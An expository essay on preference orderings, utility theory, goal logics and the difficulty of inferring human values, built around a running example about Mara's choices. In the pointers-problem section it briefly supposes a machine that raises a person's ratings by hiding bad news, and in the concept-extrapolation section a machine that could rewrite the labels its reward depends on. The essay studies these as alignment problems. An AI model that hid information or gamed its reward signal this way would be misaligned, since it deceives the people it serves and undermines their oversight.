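# Goals as preference orderings over possible worlds, and how far they can be inferred from behaviour

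## Worlds, preferences and utility functions

A preference ordering ranks the ways things could be, from worse to better, as a particular being sees them. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use such orderings to state what someone wants more exactly than a list of goals can. Suppose Mara has been offered a job abroad, but her father at home needs care. Knowing that she wants a good career and a good family life tells us little about which life she would prefer, because it leaves out how much of one she would give up for the other. An ordering of the lives open to her would show which she prefers, or that she has no settled preference. Economists often summarise an ordering in a utility function, which gives each possibility a number, higher for those more preferred. People fit this picture imperfectly, because their rankings have gaps and shift with time and context. Any person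 or machine trying to work out someone else's rankings also has only uncertain evidence.

### Possible worlds

The items in the ranking are possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* starts with a woman at her desk. Her situation is part of the situation in her house, which is part of the one in her city, and so on past the galaxy to a situation that includes everything, which is the actual world. Each complete way that history could have gone differently is another possible world. Logicians define the same completeness in terms of statements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Metaphysics* describes a world as a maximally consistent set of statements, one that contains, for any statement, either the statement or its denial.

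A world therefore includes its history, and wants often depend on history. Suppose Mara has promised to pay off a debt by Friday. She pays it in one world, and a stranger pays it in another. The debt is gone by Friday evening in both, so only their histories show whether she kept her promise. A world also includes the being that has the wants, and some wants are about that being's own state, such as wanting to be in no pain. *Values*, an introductory page on the theory of agents, uses pain as its example of an internal state that people have preferences over.

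Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, state the requirement in a form that planning software could use. The set of outcomes must distinguish every consequence that the agent cares about and that its actions might affect. They add that an outcome may be the whole sequence of states over the agent's lifetime. In their example, a hungry monkey has the goal of having bananas. Outcomes in which it has bananas still differ in how long it took to get them, how good they are, and whether the monkey slipped on a peel along the way. These differences are lost if the goal is treated as simply met or unmet, even though many outcomes with bananas are worse for the monkey than many without.

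Nobody can write down a whole world, so worked examples replace it with a short list of features chosen to cover whatever is at stake in the decision.

Preferences are defined over worlds rather than actions mainly because the worth of an action depends on its results. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), whether someone would rather have a load of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether she intends to keep warm or build a shelter. In Wellman and Doyle's scheme, the ranking of plans follows from the ranking of outcomes. When each plan has a predictable result, one plan is at least as good as another exactly when its result is at least as good. If circumstances change, the same plans can lead to different results, so their ranking can change while the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Ranking worlds also covers cases where a person cares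 about the act itself, such as keeping a promise, because a world's history includes the acts performed in it.

Ranking sensations rather than worlds would also fail to capture some goals. Mara wants her father to be well looked after. A convincing false report that he was would give her the same sensations as a true one, but she would not have what she wants. *Values* grants that an agent could have values defined directly over its observations, but calls this "a fairly impoverished type of value structure". An ordering of worlds can still take sensations into account, since worlds contain them.

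### Whose wants

A sentient being, or a sentient for short, has experiences that can go well or badly for it. People are the main example, and animals are another. The term identifies whose wants matter, but sentience is not part of the mathematical definition of an ordering. Any relation with the right structure counts, whether it belongs to a person, a chess program or a committee.

Philosophers disagree about how far real preferences extend beyond sentient beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, those who take preferences to be mental states attribute them to humans and perhaps the higher animals, and hold that machines, plants and institutions only behave in ways an observer can describe as choosing. Functionalists identify a preference by the role it plays in producing behaviour, so on their account a machine may have preferences as real as a person's.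 Neither view settles whether a machine's preferences would matter morally.

### Mara's four worlds

Mara can take the job abroad (A) or stay to care for her father (S). Each option has an improved version (A+ or S+) with better pay and everything else the same. Each world has a score on each of two features, and higher scores are better.

| World | Career | Family |
|---|---|---|
| A: job abroad | 3 | 1 |
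| A+: job abroad, better pay | 4 | 1 |
| S: stay | 1 | 3 |
| S+: stay, better pay | 2 | 3 |

She prefers A+ to A and S+ to S, but cannot rank either job world against either staying world. Her answers fit a simple rule that one world is at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on both features. Specialists in multi-criteria decision-making also describe options by their scores on several features. In Cailloux and Destercke's *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2017), for example, a gardener compares vegetables by taste, number of meals provided and price.

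### Better, tied and incomparable

All the vocabulary grows from one relation, "at least as good as", which the symbol ≽ abbreviates. For any two worlds X and Y:

- X is strictly better than Y when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not.
- X and Y are tied when both hold.
- X and Y are incomparable when neither holds.

Mara's case shows that incomparability is different from a tie. If A and S were tied, A+ would be better than S, because it is better than A. But Mara does not find A+ better than S. She has no ranking of A and S, and she still has none when A's salary is raised.

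An ordering is *reflexive* if every world is at least as good as itself. It is *transitive* if X ≽ Z whenever X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z. It is *complete* if, for every pair of worlds, at least one is at least as good as the other, so that no pair is incomparable. A reflexive and transitive relation is a *preorder*. A *partial order* is a preorder in which no two different worlds tie. Mara's ordering is an incomplete partial order. Many writers use "partial" loosely, to mean only that some pairs are incomparable.

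Disciplines differ in how much they assume about preferences. Wellman and Doyle assume completeness, as economists generally do. Liu's *New Logical Perspectives on Ceteris Paribus Preference* requires only a set of worlds and a preorder on it, which allows incomplete preferences like Mara's.

A well-known argument for transitivity is that someone with cyclic preferences can be exploited. For example, a stamp collector might prefer stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and be willing to pay ten cents for each swap she likes. If she starts with A, a dealer can charge her to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with the same stamp and thirty cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that a preferred swap is always worth paying some amount for, whatever swaps came before, and a critic can deny that.

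There are also apparent counterexamples to transitivity. In one, a thousand cups of coffee are lined up, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each neighbouring pair seems tied, but the first and last cups plainly are not. One reply is that such cases show the limits of a person's palate and don't count against transitive preference as an ideal. That seems right for the coffee, but it is less convincing for someone whose ranking runs in a circle because a different feature strikes her in each comparison.

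### From an ordering to numbers

If an ordering of finitely many worlds is complete and transitive, a utility function can represent it by assigning each world the number of worlds it is at least as good as, including itself. If X ≽ Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as every world that Y is at least as good as, so X's utility is no lower than Y's. If X is strictly better than Y, its utility is higher by at least one, because X is included in its own count but not in Y's.

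Suppose Mara's colleague Tom faces the same four worlds and cares only about career. S gets a count of 1, S+ gets 2, A gets 3 and A+ gets 4. For someone who cared only about family, A and A+ would tie at 2, and S and S+ would tie at 4.

Conversely, an ordering with a utility function must be complete and transitive, because the ordering of numbers is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states both directions as a theorem about finite sets. The restriction matters because, if career and family could vary continuously, a person who always put career first and used family only to break ties would have a complete and transitive ordering that no utility function represents, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954.

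No single utility function can represent Mara's ordering. It would have to rank A above S, S above A, or the two as equal, and she accepts none of these. Adding her career and family scores gives A and S 4 each, and A+ and S+ 5 each. That ranks A+ above S, which she has not done, and it weights the two scores equally, which was the choice of whoever added them. A set of utility functions, in her case the career score and the family score, can represent her ordering while leaving such pairs unranked.

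Tom's numbers represent only the order of his preferences, so any relabelling that keeps that order works equally well. For example, 1, 2, 3, 4 could become 1, 2.9, 3, 4. The choice between these sets doesn't matter while Tom chooses among certainties, but it can matter when he considers a gamble. If he is offered S+ for sure or a coin toss between S and A+, the coin toss averages 2.5 with either set of numbers. That is higher than the value of S+ in the first set (2) but lower than its value in the second (2.9).

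### The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

Almost every real decision is a gamble of some kind, so this is a serious defect. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern repaired it in 1944 by ranking lotteries as well as certainties, a lottery being a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Their theory asks four things of such a ranking:

- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
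- **Transitivity.** If one lottery is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- **Continuity.** If one option lies between a worse and a better one, some mixture of the worse and the better is exactly as good as it.
- **Independence.** Replacing one prize in a lottery with another at least as good, and leaving the rest alone, never makes the lottery worse.

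A ranking meets all four exactly when some utility function gives the preferred lottery the higher expected utility, which is the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The ranking determines this function except for its zero point and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in their zero point and the size of a degree. If *u* is one such function, every other has the form *au* + *b*, with *a* positive.

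We can assign utilities by finding options between which an agent is indifferent. If Tom is indifferent between A for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of A+ and a one-quarter chance of S, then the utility of A lies three-quarters of the way from that of S to that of A+. A is therefore 0.75 if S is set at 0 and A+ at 1, and 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. This proportion is a fact about Tom that his ordering of A+, A and S does not contain.

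Critics have attacked each axiom. Against continuity, many people say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a harder case, against independence, in the 1950s. In one version, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery of 100 tickets in which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of them also prefer a lottery in which 33 of the 100 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400, when all the other tickets pay nothing. The second choice is the first with $2,400 taken off the same 66 tickets in both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 to prefer the 34 tickets too. No utility function makes both of their choices maximise expected utility,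 and plenty of people who choose this way see nothing wrong with it.

Leonard Savage extended the approach in 1954 to cases where the probabilities are not given. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to each "state of the world", and if a person's preferences among acts are sufficiently orderly, they determine both her probabilities and her utilities. His states cover only what she is uncertain about and cannot control, such as whether it will rain, while the outcomes cover what she cares about. A possible world in the sense above includes both.

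Utility in this sense has no necessary connection with pleasure. Nineteenth-century economists used the word to mean pleasure, and their successors kept the word but dropped that meaning. Utilities also can't be compared between people. Two people could rank every lottery the same way even if one finds the best outcome wonderful and the other finds it merely the least bad.

### Three meanings of "preference"

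"Mara prefers staying" might describe what she does, what she thinks or what would be good for her. Much confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

Revealed preference theory in economics treats a preference as a pattern of choice, so a preference for staying is just a disposition to stay when leaving is possible. Most philosophers take a preference to be a mental judgement that helps to explain the choice. They point out that a choice also depends on belief, since Mara might stay because she wrongly thinks the job has gone to someone else. People also have preferences about matters they will never get to choose, such as which lottery ticket wins. Defenders of the choice reading answer that economists can often do their work without examining what causes choices. But Cailloux and Destercke note that von Neumann and Morgenstern based measurement on an "immediate sensation of preference",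 which is a mental notion.

What would be good for Mara is a separate question from what she prefers. Some moral philosophers define a person's welfare as the satisfaction of her preferences, but people want some things out of ignorance, and some of what they want defeats their own purposes. The usual response is to count only what she would want if she were calm, well informed and reasoning without error, which is hard to find out. Even a fully informed preference can differ from what is good for the person. Mara could judge S better than A entirely for her father's sake, knowing that her own life would be worse.

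A being's preference ordering ranks worlds by its own judgement of which are better. Its choices are evidence about that ordering, and its welfare may differ from both. If preference were only choice, completeness would be almost automatic, since Mara must either board the plane or not. But she can board it and still have no view about which life is better, so an ordering based on her judgement may be incomplete.

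## How a wish becomes an ordering of worlds

People seldom say how they rank whole worlds. They say they want coffee or a dry weekend, and each such wish concerns one feature that a world either has or lacks. To get an ordering from wishes, we need a rule that turns each wish into comparisons between worlds. Logicians and computer scientists have proposed several such rules.

### The simplest rule

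Under the simplest rule, if Mara wants coffee, every world with coffee is at least as good for her as every world without it. Suppose her possible mornings differ in only three yes-or-no features, which makes eight worlds.

| World | Coffee | House standing | Dry weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | no |
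| 6 | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | yes | no |
| 8 | no | no | no |

In World 6, Mara drinks coffee in the rain outside the ruins of her house. In World 3, she has no coffee, but the house is standing and the sky is clear. The rule ranks World 6 at least as high as World 3, which is not what anyone who asks for coffee means.

Adding a wish for the house to stay standing doesn't help. By the same rule, every world with the house standing is at least as good as every world where it has burnt down. The coffee wish makes World 2 (coffee, no house) at least as good as World 3 (house, no coffee), and the house wish makes World 3 at least as good as World 2, so Mara would have to be indifferent between losing her coffee and losing her house.

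Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, proved that the same thing happens with any number of logically independent wishes. Worlds that meet some but not all of the wishes tie with one another, so the ordering has at most three levels: complete success, partial success and complete failure. Suppose Mara also wants dry weather. World 6 is at least as good as World 3 because it has coffee, World 3 is at least as good as World 5 because it is dry, and World 5 is at least as good as World 6 because the house is standing. All three therefore tie, although the only difference between Worlds 5 and 6 is that the house is standing in World 5. Replacing "at least as good" with "strictly better" in the rule would make any two independent wishes contradict each other.

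### Other things equal

Wellman and Doyle proposed a rule that compares worlds with and without a feature only when they are the same in every other way. In the rule, (*p*, *r*) is a world that has the feature *p*, and (not-*p*, *r*) is a world that lacks it, where *r* lists all the other features. Then *p* is a goal for Mara when (*p*, *r*) ≽ (not-*p*, *r*) for every *r* that is possible both with *p* and without it. It is a strict goal when at least one of these preferences is strict. If having coffee is a goal for Mara, she may be indifferent to it in some circumstances, but having it never makes her worse off.

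Suppose Mara wants coffee and wants her house standing, and has expressed no wish about the weather. Her wishes then rank these pairs:

- The coffee wish gives 1 ≽ 3, 2 ≽ 4, 5 ≽ 7 and 6 ≽ 8.
- The house wish gives 1 ≽ 2, 3 ≽ 4, 5 ≽ 6 and 7 ≽ 8.
- Transitivity adds 1 ≽ 4 and 5 ≽ 8.

The rule therefore ranks 10 of the 28 possible pairs. In two of the 18 unranked pairs, Worlds 2 and 3 and Worlds 6 and 7, each world meets the wish that the other fails. The other 16 pairs differ in weather. The rule doesn't rank World 1 above World 8, even though World 1 has the coffee and the house and World 8 has neither, because we haven't been told how Mara feels about the weather. She might hate dry weather enough to prefer World 8.

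If she wants dry weather as well, the number of ranked pairs rises to 19. In each of the remaining nine, choosing either world means giving up one thing she wants for another. World 2 meets two of her wishes (coffee and dry weather) and World 7 meets only one, but that one is the house, so counting wishes would be a poor way to rank them. The share of unranked pairs grows with the number of wishes. With ten independent wishes there are 1,024 worlds, and the rule ranks only about 11 per cent of the pairs.

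Mara may still have a preference between two worlds that her wishes leave unranked. She almost certainly prefers World 3 to World 2, since a house matters more than a cup of coffee, but her two wishes don't imply this. Doyle and colleagues proved that no rule could safely infer more rankings from the wishes alone, because for any unranked pair, some ordering consistent with all the wishes puts the first world above the second, and another does the reverse. The proof doesn't settle whether Mara's own ordering also has gaps.

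Their logic also handles wishes of the form "coffee rather than tea". It compares worlds with coffee and no tea to worlds with tea and no coffee, again holding everything else fixed.

Planning programs often split a goal into parts and pursue each separately. This can fail because, in this logic, part of a goal is not always a goal itself. Suppose Mara wants to sell her house and buy another. Doing both is best, doing neither is next, buying without selling leaves her with two mortgages, and selling without buying leaves her homeless. "Sell and buy" is then a goal, but neither "sell" nor "buy" is, because doing only one is worse than doing neither. A program that treated them as separate goals and achieved only one would leave her worse off than if it had done nothing.

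Even a genuine goal can be a mistake to pursue. Mara prefers coffee with everything else held fixed, but making coffee also changes other things, and she may leave a pan on the stove. As Wellman and Doyle note, achieving a goal doesn't always raise expected utility, because it may also have bad consequences.

### Conditions and exceptions

Many wishes hold only in some circumstances. Wellman and Doyle's example is someone who wants to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and not otherwise. Neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal for this person, since each is sometimes worse than the other.

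Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, built a logic for such wishes. Its basic statement is "ideally B, given A", which is true when B holds in all the best worlds among those where A holds. He imagines someone who prefers coffee, prefers tea if the urn is empty and coffee will take a while, but prefers coffee despite the wait if it is late at night. Under the rule of the previous section these wishes conflict, because a goal admits no exceptions. In Boutilier's logic they are consistent, and the following ordering satisfies all of them:

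1. Coffee without a delay.
2. Tea in the daytime, when coffee would be delayed.
3. Coffee late at night, after a delay.
4. Everything else.

A more specific wish can override a more general one because each is about the best worlds in a different set. The general wish for coffee is only about the best worlds overall, which are on the first level. The best worlds with a delay are on the second level, and in them the person has tea. The best worlds with a delay late at night are on the third level, and in them the person has coffee.

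This can have odd consequences. Suppose someone wants an umbrella if it's raining, but not if it's raining and they are driving. Then when it rains, they would ideally walk rather than drive, since the best rainy worlds include an umbrella and the best rainy worlds with driving don't. Yet someone who would much rather drive could say both things without sounding confused. Boutilier's explanation is that they expect not to have the car, so "I want my umbrella if it's raining" describes likely rainy days rather than the best ones. Anyone interpreting a wish therefore has to work out whether the speaker means the likely situations or the best ones.

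Allowing exceptions also makes it harder to draw conclusions from a wish. Suppose blemished parts should ideally be painted, and a factory robot finds one bound for a particular warehouse. It can't conclude that it should paint the part, because the warehouse might be an unmentioned exception. Boutilier fills such gaps by assuming that every world is as good as the stated wishes allow, an idea borrowed from work on default reasoning. The warehouse then makes no difference, so the robot paints the part.

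Under that assumption, if coffee is Mara's only stated wish, every world with coffee ranks at the top, including those where the house has burnt down, and every world without coffee ranks below them. If she also states her wish for a house, the worlds with both coffee and a house rank at the top and all others tie below them. Boutilier acknowledges that once one wish has failed, the method no longer ranks worlds by the other. He points to variants that count broken wishes, but these would still treat losing a house as equal to losing a coffee. His assumption works best when the user has already mentioned everything important.

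Asking the user to rank every world would take far too long, because even twenty yes/no features give more than a million worlds. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, avoids this by recording which features each preference depends on. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) describes a version in which each feature is a node in a diagram, with arrows coming from the features that affect preferences about it. A table beside each node gives the preferred value for each combination of those features' values, other things equal. If each of the twenty features depends on at most two others, the tables need at most 80 lines in total.

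*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses the example of a diner who prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish. If she also prefers meat to fish when the wine is the same, these three preferences rank all four meals. From best to worst, they are meat with red, meat with white, fish with white, and fish with red. Her wine preferences order the two meat meals and the two fish meals, and her preference for meat puts meat with white above fish with white.

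She might disagree with the middle step, though. When she said she preferred meat to fish, she was probably thinking of each with its matching wine, and she might well prefer fish with white to meat with white. The CP-net compares them with the same wine because "other things equal" requires it. To express what she meant, she would have to let her preference between meat and fish depend on the wine, or treat each meal as a single item.

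CP-nets handle the umbrella example more easily than Boutilier's earlier logic does. One line of the table covers walking in the rain and another covers driving in it, and neither implies anything about whether she would rather walk or drive. But an exception no longer overrides a general wish, so somebody has to list it in advance.

If the arrows in a CP-net form no loops, a program can find the best world quickly by choosing the best value for each feature in turn, starting with features that depend on no others. Deciding whether one world is better than another is harder, because it can require a search through long chains of single-feature improvements. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) reports that this problem is NP-hard even without loops, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

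### "The more people smile, the better"

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses the term "partial preference" for a single comparison that someone makes within a mental model while holding everything else fixed. His first definition, in *Partial preferences and models*, divides the features of a world into a foreground, which the person is thinking about, and a background. The preference consists of two foreground values, *y*⁺ and *y*⁻, such that (*y*⁺, *z*) is better than (*y*⁻, *z*) for every background *z*.

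This resembles Wellman and Doyle's definition, but Armstrong lets *z* vary only within a normal range. When he decides whether to walk or run home, he treats Sweden's GDP and the position of the Voyager 2 spacecraft as background. They would matter if Sweden's GDP fell to zero or Voyager 2 were about to land on his head, but his mental model doesn't cover those cases. The restriction is realistic, because people who say they want coffee take for granted that nobody has poisoned it. Under a strict reading of Wellman and Doyle's definition, hardly anything is a goal, since even coffee isn't better than no coffee if someone has poisoned it.

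A preference like wanting ice cream rather than a kick needs only two foreground values, but a preference that as many people as possible should smile needs more. If *w*(*n*, *v*) is the world where *n* people smile and *v* describes everything else, someone with this preference ranks *w*(2, *v*) above *w*(1, *v*), and *w*(1, *v*) above *w*(0, *v*). Armstrong's first definition can't produce this chain of three worlds because it pairs each *y*⁻ world with one *y*⁺ world.

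He therefore redefined a partial preference as a preorder. For smiles, *w*(*m*, *v*′) ≽ *w*(*n*, *v*) exactly when *v* = *v*′ and *m* ≥ *n*. If there are three people, each *v* gives a chain of four worlds, from no smiles at the bottom to three at the top. Worlds with different *v* aren't ranked against each other, so the preference doesn't imply that a world at war with more smiles is better than a world at peace with fewer.

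Armstrong means each preorder to represent only one of a person's preferences. Another preference can divide the world up differently and have its own preorder, and combining the preferences into a utility function is a separate, later problem. A commenter on *Toy model piece 1* objected that if all worlds have the form (*n*, *v*), people can express preferences only about *n*. That would be a serious fault if a single preorder had to represent all of a person's preferences.

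Armstrong came to think that preorders were too general, since they include tangled structures unlike any simple thought. In *Toy model piece #4* he replaced them with a one-to-one map that takes each world to a slightly worse one, for example by removing one person from it. Repeating the step produces a chain. This avoids having to divide every world into a number *n* and a background *v*. No single background fits every value of *n*, since *n* could be the population of an idyllic village, of Earth or of a civilisation spread across the stars. However, a one-to-one map can't represent a preference for apples over both bananas and peaches, because it would have to send one apple world to two worse worlds. Armstrong therefore split that preference into two.

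### Equal in which respects?

All these rules compare worlds that are equal in other respects, so they need a list of the features that count as other respects. Wellman and Doyle's raincoat example shows that the choice of list can change what counts as a goal. Suppose the list includes whether someone is wearing a raincoat, whether they are "in a raincoat and out of the rain", and whether they are "without a raincoat and out of the rain". When it's dry, taking off the raincoat changes the other two features as well, so no two dry worlds differ only in the raincoat. The rule can compare only rainy worlds, where wearing the raincoat is better, so wearing one becomes a goal. A different list would make not wearing one a goal, even though the person's preferences are the same.

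Wellman and Doyle also claim that if *p* is a goal under a description in which every combination of features is possible, it is a goal under every description. Mara's coffee is a counterexample. Suppose we replace the feature "the house is standing" with "matching", which is true when she has coffee and the house is standing, or has no coffee and the house is burnt. The new features still identify each world uniquely, and every combination is still possible. But when "matching" is held fixed at false, the comparison is between coffee with a burnt house and no coffee with a standing one. Mara prefers the second, so coffee is no longer a goal.

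Nobody would describe a morning that way, but the reason is how people think about houses and coffee, which the logic doesn't capture. Wellman and Doyle recommend looking for more fundamental features, such as being dry rather than wearing a raincoat. That is good advice, but someone still has to judge which features are fundamental to the person.

The list may also have to change when people discover possibilities they hadn't foreseen. *Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, extends CP-nets to these cases, with rules that keep the revised preferences consistent and change the original ones as little as possible. The rules help once someone has worked out what the new possibility means to her, which can be the hardest part.

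### The pointers problem

Suppose a machine has to rank worlds on Mara's behalf. Her wishes depend on how she describes the worlds, but the machine describes them in its own way. In John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem*, an AI shows a person pictures of two worlds and asks which is better. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it. The person ranks the worlds about equally, though he would much prefer the one without the genocide.

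He cares about a latent variable, which is part of his picture of the world but which he infers rather than observes. Much of what people want is like this. Mara judges whether her father is well looked after from phone calls, visits and how he sounds. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* gives two more examples, other people's happiness and the condition of beings nobody knows exist. A machine that relied only on Mara's ratings of worlds would aim to raise her estimates of these things, which it could do by hiding bad news.

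To do better, the machine has to find the thing in its own model that her concept refers to, and aim at that. Several things can prevent this. Her concept may match nothing in the machine's model, or nothing in the physical world. She may never have estimated the thing, and even if she used everything she has seen perfectly, she might not be able to work out its value. Allowing her ordering to be incomplete wouldn't help, because the comparisons she does make would still be about latent variables.

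A related problem arises when a single agent changes its model of the world. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in a 2011 paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is the set of objects and properties that a model uses. Suppose a machine has the goal of making diamonds, and carbon atoms are basic objects in its model of physics. If it then learns that atoms have parts, its goal refers to something that its new model doesn't contain.

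De Blanc explored ways of translating between the two models. For each state *x* in the new model, a translation gives the probability *φ*(*y* | *x*) that the old state *y* is its counterpart. The utility of the new state is then the average

*U*<sub>new</sub>(*x*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *φ*(*y* | *x*) *U*<sub>old</sub>(*y*).

If a new state corresponds to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, it is worth 7. This is easy to calculate once we have the translation *φ*. To find one, De Blanc looked for translations that make the two models behave as similarly as possible, so that corresponding states change in similar ways. This works well when the new model is a more detailed version of the old one, but it is less reliable when the person cared about something besides how things behave.

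### Grounding and extending concepts

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a symbol comes to stand for something outside itself. Armstrong treats it as an empirical matter. If some pattern in Mara's brain reliably predicts whether she is rich, we can take that pattern to stand for being rich. Anyone who searched through enough contrived patterns would find some that fit by chance, so the method has to limit which patterns count.

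Being rich also goes with owning a large house, not worrying about bills and having the respect of certain neighbours. Armstrong calls such associations a web of connotations. They mostly occur together in ordinary life, so which of them Mara's symbol stands for matters much only in unfamiliar worlds, where some can occur without the others.

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview about his later work, Armstrong calls the breakdown "model splintering" and the attempt to extend the concept beyond it "concept extrapolation". Sometimes a concept has one clear successor, as energy did when relativity replaced Newton's physics. Temperature has two successors, one defined in physics by how energy changes with entropy and the other by how warm or cold something feels.

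In a toy example, a machine is shown pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them, and it gets a reward for the happy ones. Then it gains the ability to change the writing. It can now put "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling, so its old reward could have been for either the word or the smile. Armstrong wants the machine to detect this ambiguity and produce both possible rewards, and his company, Aligned AI, has published a benchmark that tests for this ability.

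Listing the candidates is hard. In a second test, the machine learns from images with a zero above another zero, or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any single stroke of either digit would sort the images equally well. Armstrong's group found that new, unlabelled images help to show which features matter. If zeros start appearing above ones, the useful division is between top and bottom, but if the new images combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it is between left and right.

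Armstrong believes that extrapolation can solve part of the grounding problem. If a machine learns from videos of happy people, the hypothesis that best fits its training is that people want such videos. He expects the hypothesis that they want actual people to be happy to rank close behind it, and far above any hypothesis about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, a machine that ruled out the first hypothesis could find roughly the right goal next. He believes this strongly but says he hasn't proved it. The experiments he describes use images with two obvious features, which are much simpler than happiness. He says that how well human values extend is more an experimental question than a theoretical one.

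### Natural food where nothing grows

Suppose Mara wants her food to be natural, but in the future machines synthesise everything edible. Under the "other things equal" rule, her wish ranks two worlds only if they differ in whether the food is natural. No food is natural in any version of this future, so her wish doesn't rank any of them against each other. It therefore wouldn't help someone choose a food supply for her.

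De Blanc's approach would match things that behave alike. The translation would therefore map a synthesised loaf that tastes, keeps and nourishes exactly like a baked one to an ordinary loaf, and count it as natural. Mara may well reject this, because she may care about how the loaf came to exist.

"Natural" is one of Armstrong's own examples of a concept that falls apart in unfamiliar settings. He suggests keeping its connotations, such as healthy, traditional and non-polluting, which extend to new worlds more easily. Treating each as a separate wish gives results for four possible food supplies:

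| Synthesised food | Healthy | Traditional | Non-polluting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread, clean process | yes | yes | yes |
| Bread, dirty process | yes | yes | no |
| Nutrient paste | yes | no | yes |
| Old-fashioned sweets, dirty process | no | yes | no |

If everything else is the same, cleanly made bread is at least as good as the other three, and bread from the dirty process is at least as good as the sweets. The paste remains unranked against that bread and the sweets. Including the connotations of the original wish therefore raises the number of ranked pairs from zero to four out of six.

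Whether these are the right four depends on why Mara wanted natural food. If she was worried about her health, the table has features she doesn't need. If she valued food that grew from the soil without anyone designing it, none of the three features captures that, and every food in the table disappoints her equally. Her past shopping may not distinguish these explanations, because the natural food in the shops she knew was often the healthy and traditional food too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the related argument that representing values as preferences leaves out the "thick semantic content" of what people care about. A list of how Mara ranks familiar foods would omit her reasons, which she would need to extend the list to new foods. We could ask her for them, but if she has never had to separate one reason from another, her answer would be partly a new decision.

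### What counts as a conscious experience?

Armstrong has proposed using machine learning to extend people's partial preferences until they compare all possible universes, and once suggested that standard techniques should already be able to do this. Wei Dai, whom Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* describes as a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to work on AI safety and metaphilosophy, objected that he couldn't see how. He values the existence of positive conscious experiences. To extend that preference to every possible universe, he would have to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind having one. He doesn't know how to do this and considers it a very hard philosophical problem. He added that people facing such questions reason philosophically about what they mean, and that if we understood that reasoning better, we might be able to program a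 machine to do it.

Armstrong replied that the difficulty belongs to the earlier stage of his proposal that grounds symbols and maps their connotations, and he agreed that standard machine learning is far from ready for it. He thereby gave up the claim Dai was attacking, but the problem remains unsolved. Connotations are useful guides because they occur together in ordinary human life. Consciousness, for example, goes with having a face, a voice and a nervous system, but an arbitrary physical system may have only one of these, or none.

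The disagreement also matters more for consciousness than for natural food. If Mara decides that "natural" will now mean "traditional", it's hard to see what fact she could be getting wrong. Armstrong takes a similar view of values in general, and says in the AXRP interview that human value has no true essence to discover. But Dai's wish is about whether other beings feel anything. If there is a fact about that, everyone who considers the question could extend the concept of consciousness in a way that seems natural to them and still judge that a world full of suffering contains no consciousness.

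## Orderings with gaps, and whether gaps are irrational

An ordering built from stated wishes leaves many worlds unranked because people state only a few of their wishes. Mara's gap between the job abroad (A) and staying with her father (S) is different, because she has thought about both lives at length and still ranks neither above the other. Some philosophers hold that a rational person would have no such gaps. Their main argument is that gaps lead people into bad trades.

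### The small-improvement argument

Mara's two lives aren't tied, because better pay would then have settled the matter. Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument. It has three premises:

- Neither A nor S is better than the other.
- A+, the same job with better pay, is better than A.
- A+ is not better than S.

By transitivity, whatever is better than A is better than anything tied with A, so A and S can't be tied.

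The improvement has to be small, because a large enough salary would presumably persuade Mara to go. Any improvement to one option breaks a tie, but a gap can remain after a small one. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) gives an example of each. Someone choosing between two pots of ten $1 bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg.

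### Incomparable, on a par, vague or unknown

Philosophers disagree about how A and S are related if they are not tied. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz treated two options as incomparable when neither is better and a small improvement to one does not make it better than the other. On his view, there is no ranking of A and S for Mara to find, and she makes no mistake whichever life she picks.

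Ruth Chang thinks that A and S are comparable after all. Her argument uses a long row of versions of staying, from dreadful to wonderful, with S in the middle and each version slightly better than the last. A is better than the first version, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that one small step can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, A is comparable with every version in the row, including S. Since neither A nor S is better and they aren't equal, she concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

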